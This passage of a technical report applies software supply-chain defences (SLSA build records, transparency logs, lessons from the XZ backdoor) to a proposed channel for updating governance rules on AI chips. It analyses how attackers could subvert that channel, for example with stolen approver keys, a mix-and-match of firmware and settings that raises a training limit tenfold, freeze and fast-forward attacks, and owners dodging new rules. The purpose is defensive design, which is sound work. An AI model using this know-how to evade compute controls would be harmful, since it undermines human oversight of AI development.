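On 11 May 2026, attackers exploited the gap between the two levels. They published 84 malicious files across 42 packages from TanStack, a JavaScript project, all with valid build records. SLSA (2026) explains how:

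1. The attackers proposed a change to TanStack's code. A badly configured automatic check ran their code with the project's own privileges.
2. That code planted malicious files in a store of components that later builds would reuse.
3. The next release build loaded those files. They copied a temporary credential from the build machine's memory and used it to sign and publish the packages.

The records correctly named TanStack's repository and build service, so a customer who checked them would have found nothing wrong. A level 3 build service would have blocked the second step. SLSA also notes that both builds that published malicious packages had failed, so an alert for packages published by failed builds could have shortened the attack by hours.

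Isolation doesn't help if the source is malicious. On 1 June, attackers used a Red Hat employee's account to add malicious code to several of the company's repositories without review. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that Red Hat's own build system then produced at least 32 malicious packages with valid SLSA records. In September, *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reported on another compromised package with a valid record.

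The latest version of SLSA therefore includes a separate track for source code, which records who made each change and whether it went through the required review. A customer who insisted on these records could have rejected the Red Hat packages. But a record of a review doesn't show that the reviewer understood the code.

Customers who rely on build records also have to trust the build service. SUNSPOT ran on SolarWinds' build server, so a record signed by that server would have listed the genuine source. Kettle, a system described in the Reproducible Builds report, runs the build in a protected area of a processor, and the processor's hardware signs the record. Customers then have to trust the processor's manufacturer instead of whoever runs the build service.

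### A public log of signed updates

An intruder could show an approver a harmless update but submit a different one for signature, or a government could secretly order a vendor to sign a special version for one customer. If only the victim receives the file, nobody else can rebuild it or examine its record. A transparency log, a public record that can be added to but not changed, makes such an update much harder to hide, as long as devices refuse any update that isn't in the log.

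Most such logs store their entries in a Merkle tree, which reduces any number of entries to one fingerprint. Take a log of four firmware releases, whose entries have the fingerprints *h₁* to *h₄*. The log's operator hashes them in pairs, then hashes the results:

*h₁₂* = *H*(*h₁* ‖ *h₂*)

*h₃₄* = *H*(*h₃* ‖ *h₄*)

*R₄* = *H*(*h₁₂* ‖ *h₃₄*)

The last value, *R₄*, is the root. Changing any entry changes the root, which the operator signs and publishes.

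An inclusion proof shows that a particular release is in the log. For the third release, the operator supplies *h₄* and *h₁₂*. The device computes *h₃* from the release's log entry, combines it with *h₄* to get *h₃₄*, then combines *h₁₂* with *h₃₄* to get a root. If that root matches the signed one, the release is in the log. The proof grows slowly with the size of the log. For a log of a million entries, it contains only about 20 fingerprints, or 640 bytes with SHA-256.

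A consistency proof shows that the operator has added entries without changing old ones. If the log grows to six releases, its new root is

*R₆* = *H*(*R₄* ‖ *h₅₆*)

where *h₅₆* is the fingerprint of the new pair. Anyone who kept *R₄* needs only *h₅₆* to check the new root. If the operator had quietly altered the second release in the meantime, the old root would no longer fit.

A dishonest operator could still keep two logs, one for the victim and one for everybody else, and each would pass its own consistency checks. Independent witnesses guard against this by remembering the last root they accepted and signing a new one only after checking that it is consistent with the old one. If devices require signatures from several witnesses, the operator can't show a victim a separate log without the witnesses' help. *Software Distribution Transparency and Auditability* (2017) describes a stricter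 arrangement, in which witnesses also require signatures from enough of the developers, and some witnesses check that the compiled program matches its source.

Under such a system, the attackers who sent malicious Notepad++ installers to about a dozen machines would have had to enter each installer in a log that the developer could read. The AOMEI attackers kept their files online for only minutes at a time, but the log entries would have been permanent. However, a log often contains only an update's fingerprint, so investigators would learn that an extra version existed but might not be able to get a copy.

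Google runs a log of Pixel phone firmware. Each entry pairs a version's name with a fingerprint of its operating system. Google's *Pixel Binary Transparency Technical Details Page* explains how an owner can connect the phone to a computer and run a program that reads the fingerprint from the phone, checks the inclusion proof, and prints "OK" or "FAILURE". Other parties continually check that the log is consistent.

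The phone doesn't check the log before it installs an update, and few owners are likely to do so by hand. Secret targeting of a Pixel phone can therefore be detected, but it could easily be missed. The same applies to Google's own Android apps, which the company has been logging since May 2026. Google's *Evolving Verifiable Trust* calls a signature a "certificate of origin" and a log entry a "certificate of intent", because someone with a stolen key could sign a file that the company never meant to release.

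Some other systems enforce logging. Web browsers accept a website's certificate only with proof that it is in a suitable log, according to *Automatic verification of transparency protocols (extended version)* (2023). *Papaya* (2021) describes a system for training AI models on data that stays on people's phones. A phone takes part only if the server's program is in a public log. Engineers can update that program without changing the phones, and auditors can check each new version for anything suspicious.

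An AI chip could make the same check in a data centre with no internet connection. *Rekor v2 GA*, from the signing service Sigstore, advises users to store each inclusion proof with the signed file. The chip could therefore receive the update, the proof and the witnesses' signatures together, by any route the operator chose.

A log can help people detect a malicious update, but it can't stop one. If attackers persuade five of seven approvers to sign a malicious update, they can log it too, and every chip will accept it. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) warns that a log loses much of its value if nobody monitors new entries. The security firm has worked on a program that alerts developers when someone uses their identity to sign something in Sigstore's log. An unexpected entry would stand out in a log with four rule updates a year, but chips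 might install the update before anyone reacted.

Even a careful monitor would have missed SUNBURST, because SolarWinds meant to release those versions of Orion and would have logged them itself. Google likewise acknowledges in *Pixel Binary Transparency* (2023) that its log can't show that the build is trustworthy.

### Would these defences have caught the XZ backdoor?

XZ Utils is a set of compression tools included in many versions of Linux. For years, its main developer maintained it as an unpaid hobby. In 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing useful improvements. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2024) describes how another account complained about slow releases, which put pressure on the main developer to share the work. By December 2022, Jia Tan could approve changes to XZ without anyone else's agreement.

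On 24 February 2024, Jia Tan released version 5.6.0 with a backdoor that could let someone with a particular private key run commands on a server without logging in. Most of the malicious code was in the public repository, disguised as compressed test files. The script that extracted this code and added it to the program was only in the release archive, a package of source code that Jia Tan uploaded separately. Such archives often contain extra files generated for convenience, so a difference from the repository wasn't suspicious in itself.

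Andres Freund, a developer at Microsoft, found the backdoor after noticing that logins on his test systems were slow. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024), he measured 0.8 seconds with the backdoor and 0.3 without it. He published his findings on 29 March, before many Linux distributions had included the affected versions in their stable releases.

Ordinary rebuilding would have missed the backdoor, because everyone who started from the malicious archive would have got the same malicious program. Malka instead compiled XZ on NixOS, another version of Linux, once from the archive and once from the repository. The results were identical at first, because the script added the backdoor only when it found signs of a Debian or Red Hat-style build. After he imitated one of those signs, the main library was 258 kilobytes when built from the archive and 210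 when built from the repository.

The comparison could therefore have worked on the systems Jia Tan was targeting, but a routine check on NixOS would have found nothing. The comparison would also have required a change in habits. Lins and colleagues looked at about 61 Debian packages that internet servers commonly depend on and found that only 10 came directly from an archive generated automatically from the repository.

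A distribution that required a complete chain of in-toto records could have rejected the release, because the chain would have had a gap where Jia Tan made the archive by hand. But an attacker who knew about the requirement could have put the script in the repository too. In the Debian discussion *Validating tarballs against git repositories* (2024), Vincent Bernat argued that the attacker would have done this if Debian had built from the repository, and that the attack would still have succeeded. Someone replied that more developers build and test the repository version, so one of them might have noticed the script. Both points seem right, because moving the script would have exposed it to more people without guaranteeing that any of them understood it.

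A transparency log wouldn't have raised an alarm, because a genuine maintainer signed the release and everyone received the same files. A second signature might have helped. *Federated Trust for Embodied Robot Capability Marketplaces* (2026) suggests requiring signatures from any two of three people: the maintainer, a Linux distribution developer and an outside auditor. Jia Tan would then have had to steal another key or persuade someone else to approve the release.

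However, Jia Tan persuaded Google in 2023 to switch off a feature when its free testing service for open-source software tested XZ, and the backdoor later relied on that feature. A bot had marked the request as ready to approve because it came from a trusted maintainer. Extra approvers of chip rules could also start approving changes because they trust the sender, so each would need the time and expertise to examine the code. They would also need to ask about any file that nobody could read, such as XZ's test files. Lins and colleagues suggest storing the commands that generate such files instead of the files themselves.

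The table compares how each defence would probably have fared against three attacks if users or their devices had enforced it.

| Defence | SolarWinds' altered build | XZ Utils | Malicious Notepad++ installers sent to a few users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent review of source | No, the repository was clean | Perhaps | No |
| Independent rebuilding | Yes | Only by comparing the archive with the repository | Only if someone obtained a malicious copy |
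| Signed build records | Probably not | Yes, unless the attacker had moved the script | Yes, because the attackers didn't control the build |
| Transparency log | No | No | Yes, if someone was watching |

### How widely do people use them?

Many projects now publish signatures and build records, but much less software checks them. Ryan (2026), in *Package managers have an integrity problem*, tested 25 package managers (programs that download code libraries for developers) against a simulated hacked server that inserted malicious code into genuine packages. Only two, Go and vcpkg, verified every package they downloaded. Nine more detected the tampering if the developer's project already contained a list of expected fingerprints.

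Only Go checked signatures by default, using a transparency log. Six others could check them after extra configuration. The remaining 18 had incomplete checks or no signatures to check.

Build records are hard to use in large organisations. At an industry meeting in September 2025, many participants were unsure how to interpret SLSA's levels, according to *S3C2 Summit 2025-09* (2026). They also had trouble verifying large numbers of records across several systems and keeping old records usable as signing keys changed.

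Logs are improving faster. Sigstore released a redesigned version of its log in October 2025 and added support for witnesses the following month. NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* explains that one of its software products, AICR, now records its signatures there by default. Doing the same for GPU firmware would let customers look for unexpected releases, but an update could still be kept secret by leaving it out of the log unless the GPUs rejected unlogged firmware.

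## How could a channel for chip rules be built to survive a break-in?

Independent builds and public logs protect a chip only if it refuses updates that lack them. The flexHEG reports give code for just one of the checks a chip would need, the short function that counts approvers' signatures. Another part of the system has to protect the version number, the expiry date and the type of device.

### Ten attacks on the published design

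The Update Framework lists ten ways to attack an update system, and the table compares them with what the three reports propose. The reports describe early designs, so most of the gaps are work still to do, and some have simple solutions.

| Attack | What the reports supply | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Installing arbitrary software | Signatures from *k* of *n* approvers | A count of distinct keys as well as distinct names |
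| Rollback to an old version | Rollback protection | A version number inside what the approvers sign |
| Fast-forward to a very high version number | Nothing | A limit on jumps, or a way to reset the number |
| Freeze | Update lifetimes and operating licences | A warning before chips stop |
| Endless data | Nothing | A size limit that applies before any other check |
| Extra software presented as necessary | Little needed if the firmware is one file | A signed list of parts if there are several |
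| Mix-and-match | Nothing | A signed statement of which settings go with which firmware |
| Software for the wrong device | Nothing | A signed list of hardware models |
| A bad server that blocks updates | Delivery by any route, including by hand | Little |
| Stolen keys | K-of-n approval and a replaceable list of approvers | A safe procedure for replacing the list |

The first gap is that one signature could count twice if the list gave two names the same public key, because the function counts each approver's name once. A mistake at the factory could cause this. TUF avoids double counting by deriving each key's identifier from the key itself.

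Mix-and-match attacks matter because Petrie and Aarne would let a smaller majority of approvers change a settings file without changing the firmware. Suppose version 12 of the rules reads the training limit in units of 10²⁴ operations and version 13 reads it in units of 10²⁵. An attacker who delivered version 13 with the old settings file would raise the limit tenfold without forging any signatures.

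The approvers could close most of these gaps by signing a manifest instead of the firmware alone. Each would sign the fingerprint

*h* = *H*(type ‖ version ‖ models ‖ start date ‖ expiry date ‖ length ‖ *H*(firmware) ‖ *H*(settings))

The type would state whether the message was an update, a lifetime extension or an operating licence, so nobody could reuse the signatures on one kind of message to approve another. Every signed file in TUF has a similar label. The IETF's *A Firmware Manifest Information Model* (2021) requires a version number that only increases, and allows the date and time to serve as that number. A guarantee processor with a secure clock could then reject any version dated in the future, which would limit fast-forward attacks.

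Petrie and Aarne let an update change the approvers but don't set out a procedure. TUF's rule for its root file would work here. It requires the new list to be signed with enough of the old keys and enough of the new ones. The signatures from the new keys prove that the incoming approvers hold working keys. Without that check, a few wrong digits in the list could leave the chips with fewer than *k* usable approvers, and nobody could ever update them again. The rule wouldn't stop a thief who already had *k* of the old keys, because the thief could create the new ones.

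### Who would do which job?

TUF and Uptane limit the damage from key theft by giving different keys different powers. A channel for chip rules could similarly divide powers among its keys.

| Role in TUF or Uptane | Who might hold it | What it would decide |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The approvers, using separate offline keys | Who may sign rules, extensions and licences |
| Targets | The approvers | Which rules chips may install |
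| Delegated targets | Rule authors and chip makers | Whether the code carries out the agreed rule and works on a given chip |
| Snapshot | A release office run by the approvers | Which firmware and settings belong together |
| Timestamp | An automated service | Which version is the newest |
| Uptane's director | Data-centre operators | When each chip installs an approved version |

The published function treats all approvers as interchangeable, so five states could approve an update that no chip maker had tested. Uptane allows a stricter arrangement in which several named roles must each sign the same description of a file. A rule update could then require signatures from the rule's authors, the maker of each chip model, and five of the seven approvers. But the maker could then veto rules for its own chips, and its government might order it to do so.

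The operating licence is the closest match to TUF's timestamp file because it specifies which version is recent enough. But while a thief with only TUF's timestamp key can do little more than hide updates for a while, whoever controls a licensing service can stop chips, either by withholding licences or by issuing licences that require a version that doesn't exist. The second method is a fast-forward attack that needs no forged firmware. A chip could prevent it by ignoring a licence's minimum version unless the licence came with the approvers' signed manifest for that version.

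Giving the director's job to data-centre operators would protect them from the approvers, because a chip would install an update only if both the operator and the approvers agreed. An attacker who stole all seven approvers' keys would still need an operator's key to reach that operator's chips. But operators may want to escape the rules, so they could choose the day of installation only up to a deadline.

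Uptane's director also checks that every computer it has on record for a car appears in the car's latest report. Each computer signs its own part, which includes a number that changes every time, so nobody can pass off an old report as new. The same check would help detect missing chips. If a data centre had 10,000 registered chips and sent 9,940 reports, its operator would have to account for the other 60. The approvers would need copies of the reports, because an operator might have moved the missing chips to a secret site.

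Uptane assumes that an attacker may control one of its two repositories but not both. This may be a poor assumption for chips, because one government could write the rules, approve them and run data centres. Separate keys add little protection if one ministry holds them all.

### How many signatures should an update need?

Suppose there are five approvers. Each has a 5% chance of losing its key to a thief, and a 5% chance of being unavailable when an update needs signing. If these events are all independent, the chances are:

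| Signatures needed | Thieves can forge an update | Approvers can't issue one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 23% | 0.00003% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 23% |

Requiring all five approvers to sign off makes forgery extremely unlikely, but the chance that at least one is unavailable is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. That would be a serious problem if chips stop when updates are late. Adding approvers can reduce both risks. When four of seven must approve, the chance of a forgery and the chance of a blocked update are each about 0.02%, one-sixth of what they are with three of five.

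Different messages could use different rows of the table. Aarne and Petrie suggest that an operating licence from any one of several major states might be enough, so that a chip would stop only if all of them refused. This would make licences very hard to block but fairly easy to forge, which is acceptable only if a forged licence can't do much. If a licence could also lower the minimum version, a thief with one key could help owners keep an old version with known flaws.

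All these figures depend on independence. Suppose there is also a chance *q* that a poisoned build reaches all the approvers and they all sign it. If *P* is the chance of a forgery from stolen keys, the total risk is

*q* + (1 − *q*)*P*

With *q* at 1%, the risk is 1.1% if three signatures are needed and 1.0% if all five are. Requiring all five would reduce the risk by about a tenth but raise the chance of a blocked update from 0.12% to 23%. If *q* were 100%, the number of signatures would make no difference to the risk.

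Having approvers compile the source themselves restores most of the benefit of requiring several signatures, because an attacker would then have to break into at least three separate build systems. If each break-in had a 5% chance of success, the risk from altered builds would again be 0.12%. This wouldn't stop malicious source code or a malicious compiler shared by every approver, so spending on source review and different compilers would probably improve security more than adding a sixth or seventh signature.

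### How fast should an update spread?

If chips install an update at an even rate over 90 days and someone discovers after five days that it is malicious, 5.6% of the chips will have it. An immediate push would have reached all of them. But a slow rollout also delays genuine fixes. After five days, 94.4% of the chips would still have the vulnerability, and the average chip would wait 45 days for the fix.

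A small trial followed by a faster rollout might be better than an even spread. In the middle row below, 1% of chips install the update on the first day and the rest install it at an even rate between day 10 and day 30.

| Rollout | Exposed if discovery takes 5 days | Exposed if it takes 20 days | Average wait for a fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even, over 90 days | 5.6% | 22% | 45 days |
| Trial, then 20 days | 1% | About 50% | About 20 days |
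| Immediate | 100% | 100% | None |

The trial is better on both counts if reviewers find problems quickly, and worse if they need three weeks. No rollout of this length would have contained SUNBURST, and a trial probably wouldn't expose an update that targets particular chips.

Dalrymple (2025), who came up with the original flexHEG concept, argued for a much faster channel in *flexHEG*, a talk on the concept's requirements. Dalrymple suggested that chips might take new rules as often as every ten minutes, so that authorities could respond to an AI catastrophe. The rules could arrive as a broadcast over a one-way link. A channel that fast would also deliver repairs in ten minutes, provided the chips still accepted them, but it would leave no time for anyone to notice a malicious rule before it reached every chip.

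The approvers could make the delay depend on the number of signatures. An update with five of seven might wait 30 days before any chip installed it, while one with all seven could be installed at once. If every update also had to appear in a public log, the other two approvers would have a month to spot an update signed with five stolen keys and raise the alarm. In an emergency, all seven approvers would be available about 70% of the time on the same 5% assumption, and otherwise the fix would be delayed. Petrie and Aarne's design seems able to support this, since they want the conditions for accepting an update to vary with its type.

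The approvers shouldn't create a fast route for anything labelled a security fix, because attackers would use the label too.

### Should everyone be bound on the same day?

A slow rollout causes another problem when an update tightens a rule. Owners who install the update first could face the new limit up to 90 days before those who install it last, so rival developers would each want to be last.

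Separating installation from activation would help. Chips could install the code over 90 days but apply the new limit only from a date in the signed manifest, by the processor's own clock. Licences would require the new version from that date, so an owner would gain nothing by not installing it. Reviewers could also study the code on working chips before it affected anyone. However, a publicly known loophole would stay open until the start date, and malicious code could ignore the date.

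The approvers could also spread the early installations evenly among owners, so that each has about 5.6% of its chips on the new version after five days. The chips in one training run would probably need compatible versions, so the approvers would have to do this cluster by cluster. This approach wouldn't work for an owner with a single large cluster.

### When a blocked update becomes a shutdown

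TUF lets each vendor's software decide how to respond to a possible freeze attack. In flexHEG the chip stops, so an attacker could stop chips just by keeping the approvers from signing until the current version expires.

The approvers' safety margin is the lifetime of each version minus the time between releases. If versions last 90 days and a new one comes out every 90 days, there is no margin, and any delay stops every chip running the latest version. If versions last 120 days, the approvers have 30 days to solve a problem, but an owner who wants to ignore the new rules also gets an extra 30 days.

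Even a month's margin would make ordinary absences very unlikely to block approval. Suppose all five approvers must sign, they try once a week, and each week there is a 23% chance that at least one is missing. If each week's absences are independent, the chance that all four attempts fail is 0.23⁴, or about 0.3%. The margin helps much less with a destroyed key or a political dispute, since neither is likely to be resolved within a month.

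The harm also depends on what the chip does when its time runs out. Petrie and colleagues describe a scenario where authorities have signed most popular models as safe to run, and most chips that serve users need no licence. Only developers who wanted to train new models or run unapproved work would apply for one. A blocked update would then delay research but leave existing services running. Aarne and Petrie think this split could make vetoes acceptable, because an approver who refused to sign would stop only AI development, not everyday use.

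A chip could also restrict itself in steps. It might warn its owner two weeks before expiry, then block new training runs, and stop completely only after another month. Each step would give the approvers more time to repair the channel.

### Going back after a bad update

Rollback protection stops chips from returning to an older version, so if version 13 turns out to be malicious, the approvers have to reissue version 12's code as version 14 and gather new signatures during the attack. They could sign version 14 in advance and lock it away, but a leaked copy would let any owner escape version 13's rules. Collecting only four of the five required signatures in advance would be safer, though any one of the remaining approvers could then release version 14 alone.

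Both TUF and Uptane advise that an error during an update shouldn't leave a device unable to recover. For chips, this suggests that the guarantee processor should raise its stored version number only after the new firmware has started and passed a test. Until then, it could return to a backup of the previous version. An owner might cut the power during every test to stay on the old version, but this would stop working when the next licence required the new version.

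Neither method is enough if the malicious version has already run and changed how the chip accepts later updates. To prevent that, the code that checks updates would have to be in memory that rule updates can't write to. If the approvers can't change that code either, any flaw in it is permanent.

A baseline ruleset has the same problem. Dalrymple argues that people can build software with no exploitable bugs, and cites as evidence HACMS, a research programme that the US defence agency DARPA ran from 2013 to 2017. That would take mathematical proofs that the code meets its specification, which Dalrymple expects AI to make much easier. Such proofs look practical for a short piece of code that checks signatures and version numbers.

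It would help less with a baseline, because the specification might be wrong. Petrie and colleagues warn that people may not know how dangerous a model is until long after its release, so permanent permission to run it is risky. Aarne and Petrie point out that better algorithms could make even computations below a fixed limit dangerous. The approvers could give the baseline an end date, perhaps five years away, and renew it with corrections. Owners would have a guarantee until then, and a mistake would last no longer.

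### Comparing the remedies

Four remedies would limit what a hijacker could do, or make it easier to recover.

| Remedy | What it protects against | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime extension | Shutdown when approvers can't issue an update | A flawed version may stay in use |
| Operator's right to delay | Malicious updates that someone discovers quickly | Fixes and new rules arrive late |
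| Limits on what rules can do | Some harms, whoever has the keys | Less freedom to respond to new risks |
| Attestation without enforcement | Shutdown and forced installation | Owners can break the rules and accept the consequences |

Lifetime extension is probably the easiest to add and the easiest to abuse, because an approver could sign an extension in secret. Petrie and Aarne note that a signature proves an approver signed something, but that proving an approver did *not* sign would probably require hardware evidence from every device that holds the key. Alternatively, chips could reject any extension that isn't in a public transparency log, so one signed in secret would have no effect. The approvers could also cap each extension at 30 days and allow no more than two in a row.

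A right to delay works best for operators who examine the update during the delay, because otherwise the attack still arrives, only later. The right should have a fixed limit, and operators should lose it when all seven approvers sign.

Limits on what rules can do would still hold if keys were stolen. Dalrymple wants owners to trust that no future firmware will reveal their data or tamper with it. Under this proposal, authorities could stop certain computations, but only under rules they had disclosed, and they would have no secret way to shut down an operation. A hijacker could then still stop chips but couldn't steal models or corrupt results. This would be hard to achieve in the design Petrie and Aarne favour, because the guarantee processor sits on the data path. The hardware would have to enforce the limit, perhaps with a processor that can block data but can't alter it or send it elsewhere.

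A ratchet, a limit that lets updates only make rules more permissive, would prevent a hijacker from locking anyone's chips but could let them remove every restriction permanently. Dalrymple also wants updates to be able to rule out certain future policies irreversibly, so that states can make credible promises. An attacker who obtained enough signatures once could use that feature to forbid all future limits on training. Irreversible changes should therefore require more signatures and a longer delay than ordinary updates. Aarne and Petrie doubt that anyone could write some of the most useful limits on updates precisely enough, such as a ban on rules that favour particular states.

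Attestation without enforcement removes the greatest dangers of the channel, as long as the hardware physically cannot block the chip. But Aarne and Petrie point out that if an agreement broke down, states would still have many unrestricted chips, which they could immediately turn to forbidden work, and the resulting race could be very fast. Enforced rules would be safer if breaking them for a few hours were enough to cause a catastrophe or gain a decisive lead. In April 2025, Aarne and Petrie didn't find it especially plausible that a few hours would be enough.

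Petrie and colleagues also suggest a middle course, in which each owner commits its own chips to a set of rules for a fixed time. The owner can't cancel the commitment, and the chips can prove to others that it exists. Two rivals could commit some of their chips at a time, each waiting for the other to do the same before committing more. They would renew well before the commitments expired, so a state that planned to leave would reveal its plan early by not renewing.

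This arrangement would have no central channel to hijack. A thief who stole one state's keys could impose rules only on that state's chips, but approvers elsewhere could neither stop the thief nor free the chips. A loophole found one month into a one-year commitment might also stay open for the remaining eleven months. The owner would need a way to install fixes without loosening the rules, and the other side would have to check that each fix did not loosen them.
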